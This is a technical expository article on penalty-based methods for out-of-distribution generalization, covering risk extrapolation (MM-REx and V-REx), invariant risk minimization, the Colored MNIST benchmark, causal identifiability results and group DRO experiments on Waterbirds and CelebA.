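# Risk extrapolation and other penalties on risks and gradients across training environments

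## Training environments, distribution shift and the idea of a penalty

Risk extrapolation is one of a family of methods for training machine learning models to work on data from new sources, a problem called out-of-distribution generalization or domain generalization. Each method uses training data from several sources, records the source of each example, and adds a penalty term to the training loss that grows when the model behaves differently across sources.

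The standard illustration of distribution shift is still a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports error rates on camera-trap images from the American Southwest. A classifier trained on ten camera locations got 19% of animal images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. These error rates come from a 2018 network and are out of date.

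### Environments, risks and shifts

An environment (many papers say "domain") is a source of training or test data with its own distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Photographs from one country could form one environment, and photographs from another country a second. The risk of a model f in environment e is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], for X and Y from environment e,

where ℓ scores a prediction against the true label.

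*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) puts numbers on the cow example. Suppose cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from the first environment and 90% of those from the second. The usual procedure, called pooled training or empirical risk minimization (ERM), is to merge and shuffle the two sets of pictures and minimize the average loss over all of them. If the sets are the same size, 85% of the cows in the merged data stand on grass, so a green background is an easy and fairly good clue. Merging discards the difference between the two environments, which is the evidence that the clue isn't stable. The methods in this family try to use that evidence.

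The ideal is to minimize the highest risk over a large set of possible environments, including those from which no data has been collected. That risk cannot be computed, so every method replaces it with a quantity computable from the training environments, plus an assumption about how new environments will differ.

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and environments can differ in either factor or both. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), which describes how labels depend on inputs.

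Whether the cow problem is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, a cow on sand is still a cow, so P(Y|X) stays the same and only the share of beach pictures changes, which is covariate shift. But if the input is only the background color, the probability of "cow" given "green" changes from place to place. A network that uses only the background has in effect turned a covariate shift into a concept shift. Arjovsky and colleagues accept that when people label images by looking at them, P(Y|X) is often stable and pooled training has a good chance of success. They expect more trouble when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray image.

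The definition of concept shift also has a hole in it. If the training data contain no beaches, the training distribution does not determine any P(Y|X) for a beach picture, so there is nothing to compare the test distribution with. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measures of concept shift can then take arbitrary values. Their repair uses optimal transport, the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another, to pair training inputs mostly with nearby test inputs, and then compares the label distributions within each pair. Most of the penalty literature predates this and simply uses the plain definition. (A warning about words: the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of new classes at test time, which is a different problem.)

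### Spurious features and invariant predictors

A spurious feature, such as the grass, is one whose relation to the label changes between environments. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, such as the animal's shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small numerical example in which the task is to predict Y by linear regression. X₁ has a normal distribution with variance σ². Y is X₁ plus noise, also of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is therefore a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The environments differ in σ².

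- Using X₁ alone, the best coefficient is 1 in every environment.
- Using both, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10 that makes 0.09 and 0.91. With σ² = 20 it makes 0.05 and 0.95.

The second regression fits far better because X₂ is nearly a copy of Y. Its mean squared error in the first environment is about 0.91, against 10 for the regression on X₁ alone. But if something fixed X₂ at one million in a new environment, the second regression's predictions would be off by about 900,000, while the rule "Y = X₁" would do no worse than before. The warning sign in the training data was a small change in the coefficient on X₂, from 0.91 in one environment to 0.95 in the other.

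Invariance alone is not enough, though, because a predictor that ignores its input and always gives the same answer also relies on a relation that never changes. A useful objective must also penalize high risk.

### Average risk plus a weighted disagreement

Most of the methods therefore minimize a sum of two parts. With m training environments:

L(f) = (1/m) · [R₁(f) + … + Rₘ(f)] + λ · D(f)

The first part is the average risk. D measures some kind of disagreement between the environments, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that disagreement counts. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, write the objectives in this form and point out that setting λ = 0 reduces them to pooled training. As λ grows, reducing D can lower L even if the model fits the training data less well. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, uses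 the same two-part loss for nearly all the methods it tests. One exception is group DRO, which has no separate penalty and minimizes the highest risk among the training environments.

Some papers sum the risks while others average them, and papers also scale D differently, so a penalty weight of 100 in one paper is not necessarily equivalent to 100 in another.

The methods differ mainly in what D compares. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, sort them by whether they seek agreement in features, in predictors or in gradients, and Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, draw a similar map. For two environments, and leaving out constant factors, the main choices look like this:

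| Quantity compared | Disagreement D | Example of a method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risks | (R₁ − R₂)² | V-REx |
| Average gradients | ‖g₁ − g₂‖² | IGA |
| Spread of gradients | ‖v₁ − v₂‖² | Fishr |
| Representations | ‖Cov(Z₁) − Cov(Z₂)‖² | CORAL |

A gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Here g is the average gradient over an environment's examples, and v is the variance of the single-example gradients around that average, computed separately for each weight. Z denotes the features the network computes before its final layer, and Cov denotes their covariance matrix.

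The risk in each environment is a single number, while the gradient has one entry per weight, so gradient methods compare much more information across environments. Two environments can have equal risks but gradients that point in opposite directions. Their average gradients can also point in the same direction while the gradients of individual examples vary far more in one environment than in the other.

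Penalties that compare representations differ from the others because they don't use the labels. Suppose one country's photographs contain twice as many cows as another's. A perfect cow detector will then produce different feature distributions in the two countries, so penalizing that difference moves the model away from the correct answer. Another group of methods combines one of the penalties above with a limit on how much information the representation carries about the input, which doesn't involve comparing environments.

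All of the comparisons between environments rely on the assumption, stated explicitly by Ye and colleagues, that features invariant across the training environments are also invariant across future ones. Without it, they write, one can only collect more domains. The spurious correlations must also vary between the training environments. If cows stand on grass 85% of the time in both countries, the grass looks as stable as the cow, and no penalty on differences can distinguish them. Randomly splitting one shuffled dataset into two "environments" causes the same problem, because every predictor then has zero disagreement apart from sampling noise.

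### Invariant risk minimization

The starting point for most of this work is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. IRM seeks a data representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Enforcing this exactly would require solving a separate optimization problem for each environment inside the main one. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a fixed number, 1.0, and penalizes the squared derivative of each environment's risk with respect to that number. If the derivative is zero in every environment, scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower any environment's risk. This condition is weaker than the original, and researchers have kept revising the penalty. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) attributes part of the penalty's weakness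 to training environments that are too similar, and uses ideas from risk extrapolation to build two new versions. The paper that introduced risk extrapolation, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), compared its methods mainly with IRM. The simpler of these, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the environments' risks.

### Colored MNIST

Nearly every method in this family has been through the same toy problem, which comes from the IRM paper. MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a two-class task with a misleading color, in four steps:

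1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a color code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other, 90% in the test environment.
4. Color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

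Color therefore agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in training and only 10% of the time at test. The shape of the digit agrees with it 75% of the time everywhere. (Some later papers swap red and green, which changes nothing.)

Consider two simple rules. The color-only rule predicts 1 for red and 0 for green, and it errs exactly when step 3 flipped the code. The shape-only rule reads the digit perfectly and errs exactly when step 2 flipped the label. Their error rates are:

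| Rule | Training environment, 90% color agreement | Training environment, 80% color agreement | Test environment, 10% color agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the pooled training data, with environments of equal size, the color rule has an error of 0.15 and the shape rule 0.25, so pooled training favors color. Color also has the lower error in the worse of the two training environments, 0.20 against 0.25. Using both features doesn't change this, because when color and shape point to different labels, color is more often right in both training environments. The most accurate rule there therefore always follows color. The only evidence against color in the training errors is that the color rule's error changes from 0.10 to 0.20 between environments, while the shape rule's stays at 0.25. If error rate serves as the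 risk, and a penalty D is zero for the shape rule, the penalized objective favors shape over color once λ · D for the color rule exceeds 0.10, the gap between their average errors.

Real networks come close to these figures. In the experiments of Arjovsky and colleagues, pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The training accuracy is slightly above the 85% that the color rule allows, so the network must have memorized some of the noise. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test. A network given only grayscale images reached 73.0% at test, near the 75% maximum for any rule that uses shape alone.

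The shift in Colored MNIST is mostly concept shift, because the probability of label 1 given a red digit is 0.9 or 0.8 in training and 0.1 at test. The inputs also shift. After the flips, color matches the digit's preliminary label in 70% and 65% of the training images and in 30% of the test images, so red high digits are more common in training than at test. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) isolates covariate shift with a variant that keeps P(Y|X) fixed and changes only which combinations of digit and color enter each environment.

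## Making risks equal across environments

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues assume that test environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments do, but possibly by more. If X-ray images from one hospital are a little darker than images from another, those from a third may be much darker. A model whose risk is nearly the same at the first two hospitals is more likely to do well at the third. Risk extrapolation therefore aims for training risks that are both low and similar across environments.

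### MM-REx: the worst extrapolated mixture

The starting point is group DRO, which minimizes the highest training risk. This is equivalent to minimizing the highest risk over all mixtures of the training environments. A mixture gives each environment a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and a model's risk on the mixture is the same weighted average of its risks on the environments. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the worst mixture is the worst single environment.

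MM-REx, short for minimax risk extrapolation, keeps the rule that the weights add up to 1 but lets some of them fall below zero. Take risks of 0.10 and 0.20. Weights of −1 and 2 give 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is where a straight line through the two risks arrives after one more step of the same size. The objective is the worst such combination:

R_MM(f) = max over w of [w₁R₁(f) + … + wₘRₘ(f)], with w₁ + … + wₘ = 1 and every wₑ ≥ w_min.

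The lower bound w_min is a hyperparameter that controls how far to extrapolate. Without it, the maximum would be infinite whenever two risks differed.

The maximum has a closed form. Suppose environment 1 has the highest risk, and write each other risk as R₁ − dₑ, with dₑ at least zero. Because the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum equals R₁ − (w₂d₂ + … + wₘdₘ). To make that as large as possible, give every other environment the smallest weight allowed, w_min. That leaves 1 − (m − 1) · w_min for environment 1, and collecting terms gives:

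R_MM(f) = (1 − m · w_min) · max Rₑ(f) + w_min · [R₁(f) + … + Rₘ(f)]

Setting w_min = 1/m forces equal weights and gives the average risk, as in pooled training on environments of equal size. Setting w_min = 0 gives group DRO. When w_min is negative, the objective gives the easier environments negative weights and the worst one a weight greater than 1. As w_min goes to minus infinity, the objective grows without bound for any model with unequal risks, leaving only models whose risks are exactly equal.

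Risk extrapolation only extrapolates along directions in which the training environments already differ, and m environments span at most m − 1 such directions. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with three types of input (0, 1 and 2) and a yes-or-no label. Environment 2 differs from environment 1 only in how often type 2 has the label "yes". Environment 3 differs from environment 1 only in how common type 0 is relative to type 1. Extrapolating from these differences pushes a model to answer 50–50 on type 2, because its label frequency varies, and to spread its capacity evenly over types 0 and 1. Pooled training would instead predict the average frequency of "yes" for type 2. But the label frequencies for types 0 and 1 never vary in training, so the method offers no protection if they change later. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) similarly concludes that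 how well the variance version extrapolates depends on how diverse the training environments are.

### V-REx: the variance of the risks

Krueger and colleagues use MM-REx mostly to explain the idea. For practical work they recommend V-REx, which they found simpler, more stable and more effective:

R_V(f) = R₁(f) + … + Rₘ(f) + β · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f))

As the penalty weight β goes to infinity, this objective too leaves only models with equal risks. The formula sums the risks. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, write V-REx with the average risk instead, so for two environments a weight of 40 in their version does the work of 80 in the original. (Their own method penalizes the standard deviation rather than the variance.)

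The variance looks like a comparison with the mean, but it is equally a comparison of every environment with every other. Take the squared difference (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)² and average it over all m² ordered pairs. The squared terms contribute twice the average of R², and the cross terms subtract twice the square of the average risk. The result is exactly twice the variance:

Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) = (1/2m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ)²

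With two environments, the variance is (R₁ − R₂)²/4, and the MM-REx objective is the average risk plus (½ − w_min) · |R₁ − R₂|, so the two methods differ only in whether they square the difference between the risks.

With three or more environments, MM-REx and V-REx can rank models differently. Suppose one model has risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and another has 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30. MM-REx scores them equally because they have the same highest risk and the same sum. V-REx gives the second a lower penalty because its variance is 0.0050, compared with 0.0067 for the first. During training, the gradient of MM-REx jumps whenever a different environment becomes the worst one, while the gradient of V-REx changes smoothly as the risks get closer together. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this explains why V-REx did better in their experiments.

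### Color against shape, worked through

In Colored MNIST, the color rule has error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training environments, and the shape rule has 0.25 in both. Using error rates as the risks:

| Rule | Sum of errors | Variance | V-REx objective | MM-REx objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color only | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.30 + 0.0025 · β | 0.20 − 0.10 · w_min |
| Shape only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

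V-REx selects shape when 0.0025 · β exceeds 0.20, or β > 80. MM-REx selects shape when −0.10 · w_min exceeds 0.05, or w_min < −0.5. Group DRO has w_min = 0, so it does not select shape.

The switch is sharper for MM-REx. Consider a model that follows color on a random fraction q of the images and shape on the rest. Its errors are 0.25 − 0.15q and 0.25 − 0.05q. The MM-REx objective is a straight line in q, so the best choice jumps from all color to all shape at w_min = −0.5. The V-REx objective is 0.50 − 0.20q + 0.0025βq², which is lowest at q = 40/β for any β above 40. At β = 80, where pure color and pure shape tie, the best blend still follows color half the time. At β = 10,000 it does so on 0.4% of images. A finite variance penalty therefore shrinks the reliance on color without ever quite removing it. (Real training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, so these exact thresholds don't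 carry over.)

This example also fits the extrapolation assumption unusually well. The environments differ only in how often color disagrees with the label, which is 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. Weighting these environments by −7 and 8 gives 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the rate in the test environment. The "extrapolated environment" here is therefore a real distribution on the line through the two training distributions.

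### Negative probabilities

When some weights are negative, a weighted combination of the training environments' risks is often not the risk under any probability distribution. A model's risk is the sum, over all possible examples, of each example's probability times its loss, so a weighted combination of risks equals the risk under the same weighted combination of probabilities. Negative weights can make some of these combined probabilities negative.

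In an example from Krueger and colleagues, two binary features equal 1 with probabilities (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, 0.9), (0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.9) in four training environments, and w_min is −0.5. Putting the largest allowed weight, 2.5, on the last environment and −0.5 on each of the others makes the first feature equal 1 with probability 0.8, a reasonable extrapolation from 0.4 and 0.6. But the second feature then equals 1 with "probability" 1.7 and 0 with "probability" −0.7, because the training environments already covered most of its possible range and left little room to extrapolate.

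This means MM-REx sometimes protects against environments that could not exist. Also, even if every environment's risk is a convex function of the model's weights, and so easy to minimize, a combination with negative coefficients need not be convex. Krueger and colleagues leave the effect on training as an open question. However, the objective can't go to minus infinity, because equal coefficients are always allowed (for any w_min up to 1/m), so the maximum is never below the average risk.

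### Why the penalty may raise the lowest risk

There are two ways to close a gap between risks, and one of them is to do worse in the best environment. Both methods allow this. In MM-REx, every environment except the worst has the coefficient w_min, so with a negative w_min the objective falls when those environments' risks rise. In V-REx, differentiating the objective shows that each training step multiplies the gradient of environment e by

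1 + (2β/m) · (Rₑ − average risk).

For the color rule, this factor is 1 − 0.05β in the environment with error 0.10. When β is above 20, the factor is negative and training pushes that environment's risk up.

Switching from color to shape raises the error in both training environments and helps only at test time. Krueger and colleagues observed this pattern in trained networks. Of the penalty weights they plotted, β = 100 gave the lowest risk in the worse of the two training environments, so group DRO would have stopped there. Larger weights raised that risk somewhat but made accuracy more even across color shifts.

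Penalizing differences in risk can be a problem when one environment is harder than the rest. If one hospital's images are blurry, no model can do well on them, and the penalty can only equalize risks by making predictions worse at the other hospitals. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between high risk caused by a model that has learned too little and high risk caused by noisier data.

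### When equal risks identify the causes of the label

Under suitable assumptions, making risks equal is enough to recover how the label actually arises. The setting is a structural equation model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes plus random noise. An intervention changes one of these equations. The simplest kind, written do(X = x), fixes a variable at the value x whatever its usual causes are. The proofs in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* use three assumptions:

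- The inputs include all the direct causes of the label.
- The environments come from interventions on the inputs, never on the label's own equation.
- The label is equally noisy at every input, a condition known as homoskedasticity.

In the proofs, a predictor "satisfies REx" if it has the lowest risk among all predictors whose risks are exactly equal across environments. This definition in effect makes the penalty weight infinite.

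The first theorem assumes linear equations with normally distributed noise, and squared-error loss. If the environments include three different do-interventions on each input variable, a linear predictor that satisfies REx has the same coefficients as the label's equation.

A wrong predictor can have equal risks under two interventions. Let Y = 2X plus noise, and let the predictor be 1.5X. If an intervention fixes X at x, the expected squared error is 0.25x² plus the noise variance. Fixing X at 1 and at −1 therefore gives the same risk, even though the coefficient is wrong. A third intervention that fixes X at 2 gives a higher risk, which reveals the error.

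The general proof works the same way:

1. Suppose some coefficients are wrong, and among the variables that have them pick the last one in causal order, Xⱼ. No other wrongly weighted variable then depends on Xⱼ.
2. Fix Xⱼ at x. The prediction error is (coefficient error) · x plus a remainder whose distribution doesn't depend on x.
3. The expected squared error is therefore a quadratic function of x, and its leading coefficient, the square of the coefficient error, isn't zero.
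4. Such a function takes any one value at most twice. Three different values of x cannot all give the same risk, which contradicts the assumption of equal risks.

The theorem requires only the mean squared prediction error to match across environments, whereas earlier work on invariant causal prediction required the whole distribution of errors to match. But the theorem requires many environments, and the number grows with the number of variables. Ten inputs require thirty interventions, while image benchmarks typically have a handful of environments.

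The second theorem does not assume linearity. The label can depend on its causes in any way, the predictor outputs a probability distribution over labels, and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. If a predictor satisfies REx over all possible interventions on the inputs, then for every input it outputs the true distribution of the label given the label's causes.

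The proof first shows that the true distribution has the same risk in every environment. Its expected loss at a given input doesn't vary across environments, because no intervention changes the label's equation, and the equal-noise assumption makes this loss the same at every input. Changing the distribution of inputs therefore leaves the risk unchanged. The proof then shows that any other predictor has a strictly higher risk than the true distribution in at least one environment. Such a predictor gives a different answer at some input x, and one of the environments is an intervention that always sets the input to x. Krueger and colleagues say this theorem is for insight only, because it assumes infinitely many environments.

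The regression example from the IRM paper, with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the label, shows what weaker data can do. Let X₁ have variance σ₁², and let the noise in Y and in X₂ have variances σ_Y² and σ₂². The predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

(a + b − 1)² · σ₁² + (b − 1)² · σ_Y² + b² · σ₂².

If only σ₂² differs between environments, the risks can be equal only when b = 0, and the lowest risk is then at a = 1. That is the causal predictor, and two environments were enough to find it. (If only σ_Y² differs, the same algebra gives b = 1 and a = 0, which is exactly the wrong answer.)

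Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, prove a version that covers cases like this. They call the target a minimal invariant-risk predictor. Only the label's equation has to be linear, and they don't require any particular type of intervention. Instead, they assume that no other coefficients give risks that are equal across environments and as low as the causal predictor's. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it makes clear which coefficients the environments have to rule out.

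They also show that methods looking for the causal predictor through equal risks must still assume that this predictor has the same risk in every environment. Otherwise, they will reject it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise states that such methods must assume equal noise across environments.

### The first experiments

Colored MNIST meets the three assumptions by construction. The digit is in the image, the environments change only the coloring, and the label noise is 25% for every digit. It offers just two environments, though. Krueger and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2020, in percent:

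| Method | Training | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V-REx | 71.5 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 ± 1.8 | 66.1 ± 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 ± 0.3 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| Pooled training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Grayscale images only | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |

The top three methods clearly learned to use shape, but the other two that had access to color did not. The order within the top three means little, given the error margins.

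More importantly, these results come from tuning on the test set. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRM paper's hyperparameters and replaced only the penalty, so they gave their own methods no extra tuning. But someone had chosen those hyperparameters using accuracy in the test environment, where color reverses, and a method for unseen environments isn't supposed to have that information. To their credit, Krueger and colleagues struck through the affected numbers.

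Eastwood and colleagues reran the task in 2022. V-REx reached 71.6% when the network was first trained on pooled data, close to the 72.1% of their grayscale network, but only 55.2% when it started from random weights. IRM showed a similar drop, from 69.7% to 52.5%, so the timing of the penalty matters about as much as its form.

The control experiments from 2020 are cleaner in this respect. They use simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Krueger and colleagues added noise to the agent's view of the robot's state. They also appended a noise-free copy of one or two of the state variables, multiplied by 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 at test. The copy predicts upcoming rewards better than the noisy view does, but its scale is unreliable. The test factor continues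 the difference between the training environments, as the method assumes. The researchers chose the penalty settings on one task, swinging up a pole on a cart, and then ran two others, walking and spinning an object with a finger. Averaged over ten runs, V-REx beat both IRM and pooled training. This is decent evidence that the penalty works outside digit images, although the experimenters again planted the spurious feature themselves.

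The advantage of IRM and V-REx over pooled training mostly disappeared when the data had no deliberately added spurious correlation. Krueger and colleagues also tried to predict from 37 financial indicators whether a company's value would rise the following year, treating each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Over 20 combinations of training, validation and test years, average accuracy was 54.6% for pooled training, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for V-REx, each plus or minus about five points.

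### Equal risks from the wrong features

Equal risks do not imply that a model uses invariant features. Xie and colleagues built an experiment around this gap, which they call elastic learning. It keeps the demand for equal risks and drops the demand for low ones. On Colored MNIST they minimized

R₁² + R₂² − λ · (R₁ + R₂).

Completing the square shows that this pulls each risk toward the same target, λ/2. Training used λ = 1 for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), for a target of 0.5, and then λ = 10,000, for a target of 5,000. The network thus moved through a wide range of risk levels while its risks in the two environments stayed roughly equal.

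To find out what the network was using, they trained it with two levels of label noise. At 25%, the usual level, shape is informative. At 50%, the label is independent of the digit's shape, so only color can help. They recorded the best accuracy at any point in training for test environments in which color disagreed with the label between 10% and 90% of the time. The results for the two noise levels were almost identical, so the network had learned nothing useful from shape. It predicted the label that went with the color in training after 100 epochs, but the opposite label after 200.

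How much does this damage V-REx? Less than it might seem, because V-REx also minimizes the sum of the risks.

The risks in the experiment can also only have been roughly equal. A model's risk in Colored MNIST is a linear function of how often color disagrees with the label, so if it is the same at 10% and 20%, it is the same at 50%, where color carries no information. With 25% label noise and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), no model can get below 0.56 there. A model could therefore reach a target of 0.5 in both environments only by memorizing the training images. The same argument supports V-REx, since the only way to have equal risks of 0.56 is to use shape and ignore color. In this dataset, the predictor with the lowest equal risk is the right one. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines the equal-risk constraint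 with IRM's own constraint in a two-bit problem on which IRM fails.

A more serious objection comes from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, who show that the lowest equal risk can belong to a predictor that uses spurious features. Let the label be +1 or −1, and let two spurious features A and B equal a multiple of the label plus noise of variance 1:

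| Environment | Multiple for A | Multiple for B | Multiple for A + B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Training 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| New | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each feature on its own is unstable across the training environments, but their sum is stable there. A classifier that uses the sum therefore has equal risks in both training environments, even though the sum's correlation with the label reverses in the new one. Adding the sum to the truly invariant features lowers the training risk and keeps the variance of the risks at zero, so V-REx selects the predictor that includes the sum at every penalty weight, including an infinite one.

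Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for linear data whenever there are no more environments than spurious features, provided that the features' average values in the different environments are linearly independent and the noise variance is the same in all of them. They also prove that a classifier that uses only spurious features can outperform the best invariant classifier if those features are predictive enough. These results are compatible with the theorem on three interventions per variable, because that theorem assumes far more environments. But a photograph has many background features and a typical dataset has few environments, so the pessimistic result seems closer to practice.

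With nonlinear models, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best invariant predictor in regions around the training environments and like the pooled-training solution everywhere else. If a fraction p of the training data falls outside those regions, the predictor's error rates in different environments can differ by at most p, and their variance is at most p²/4. That fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features, so the penalty quickly becomes negligible. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input falls outside the regions, and the predictor makes the same mistakes as pooled training.

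## Minimizing the risk of the worst environment

Group DRO minimizes the highest risk among the training groups:

R_DRO(f) = max over g of R_g(f)

Group DRO is attractive because it offers a guarantee without assuming anything about causes or invariant features. If the test data are a mixture of the training groups, in any proportions, the model's risk on them can't exceed R_DRO(f). Unlike risk extrapolation, group DRO also never rewards making predictions worse in the easier groups, because that doesn't lower the highest risk.

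### Groups that isolate the spurious feature

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the method work for large neural networks. Their groups are not separate sources of data. Each group is a combination of a label and a suspected spurious attribute, and they tested three datasets:

- **Waterbirds.** The researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
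- **CelebA.** The task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men account for 1,387 of 162,770 training images.
- **MultiNLI.** The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

The choice of groups can decide the outcome. In Colored MNIST, each training environment mixes images whose color matches the label with images whose color doesn't. Splitting the same data by color and label instead gives four groups, and the color rule is wrong on every image in two of them:

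| Rule | Highest error, two environments | Highest error, four color-label groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Color only | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Shape only | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Group DRO selects color with the first split and shape with the second, so its failure on Colored MNIST is consistent with its success on Waterbirds.

The second split requires someone to suspect the right attribute and label every training example with it, although the model doesn't need the attribute at test time. The labels can be imperfect, though. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for pooled training.

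### How the group weights change during training

The obvious way to train on the highest risk is to find the worst group at every step and update the model on that group alone. An earlier group DRO algorithm did roughly this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version keeps a weight for each group, starts with equal weights, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
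2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a step size and the loss is the model's loss on that example.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. If the losses stayed constant, ten draws from each group would multiply the weights by e^0.2 and e^1.0, which after normalization would move them from 0.50 each to 0.31 and 0.69. In real training, the model improves on the second group, so its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

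For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the highest risk approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, though the bound also grows with the number of groups. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental. The method adds less than 5% to computing time.

### Why the method needs strong regularization

A network large enough to fit every training example brings the loss close to zero in every group. The highest training risk is then also close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. V-REx has the same problem, since risks that are all close to zero have almost no variance. The difference between groups appears only at test time, when the network does well on the common groups it has learned and badly on the rare ones it has memorized.

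Regularization prevents this perfect fit. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was a stronger ℓ2 penalty, which charges the model for large weights. They raised its coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data instead of 300 passes on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. These are their test accuracies, in percent:

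| Dataset and training | Pooled, average | Group DRO, average | Pooled, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong ℓ2 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong ℓ2 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
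| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

CelebA fits the explanation, since both methods reach 41.1% worst-group accuracy without strong regularization. Waterbirds fits it less well. According to the paper's text, group DRO brought no improvement under standard training, but its table shows worst-group accuracy rising from 60.0% to 76.9%. Two networks can both fit the training data and still differ on new data, so the highest training loss can't fully explain the results.

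Regularization alone made pooled training worse for the rare groups. With a strong ℓ2 penalty on Waterbirds, the network could no longer fit all the training images, and pooled training fit the smallest group poorly because that group hardly affects the average loss. Training accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% with pooled training and 97.5% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, stronger ℓ2 penalties didn't help, but stopping after three passes instead of twenty did. Worst-group accuracy then reached 77.7% with group DRO and 66.0% with pooled training.

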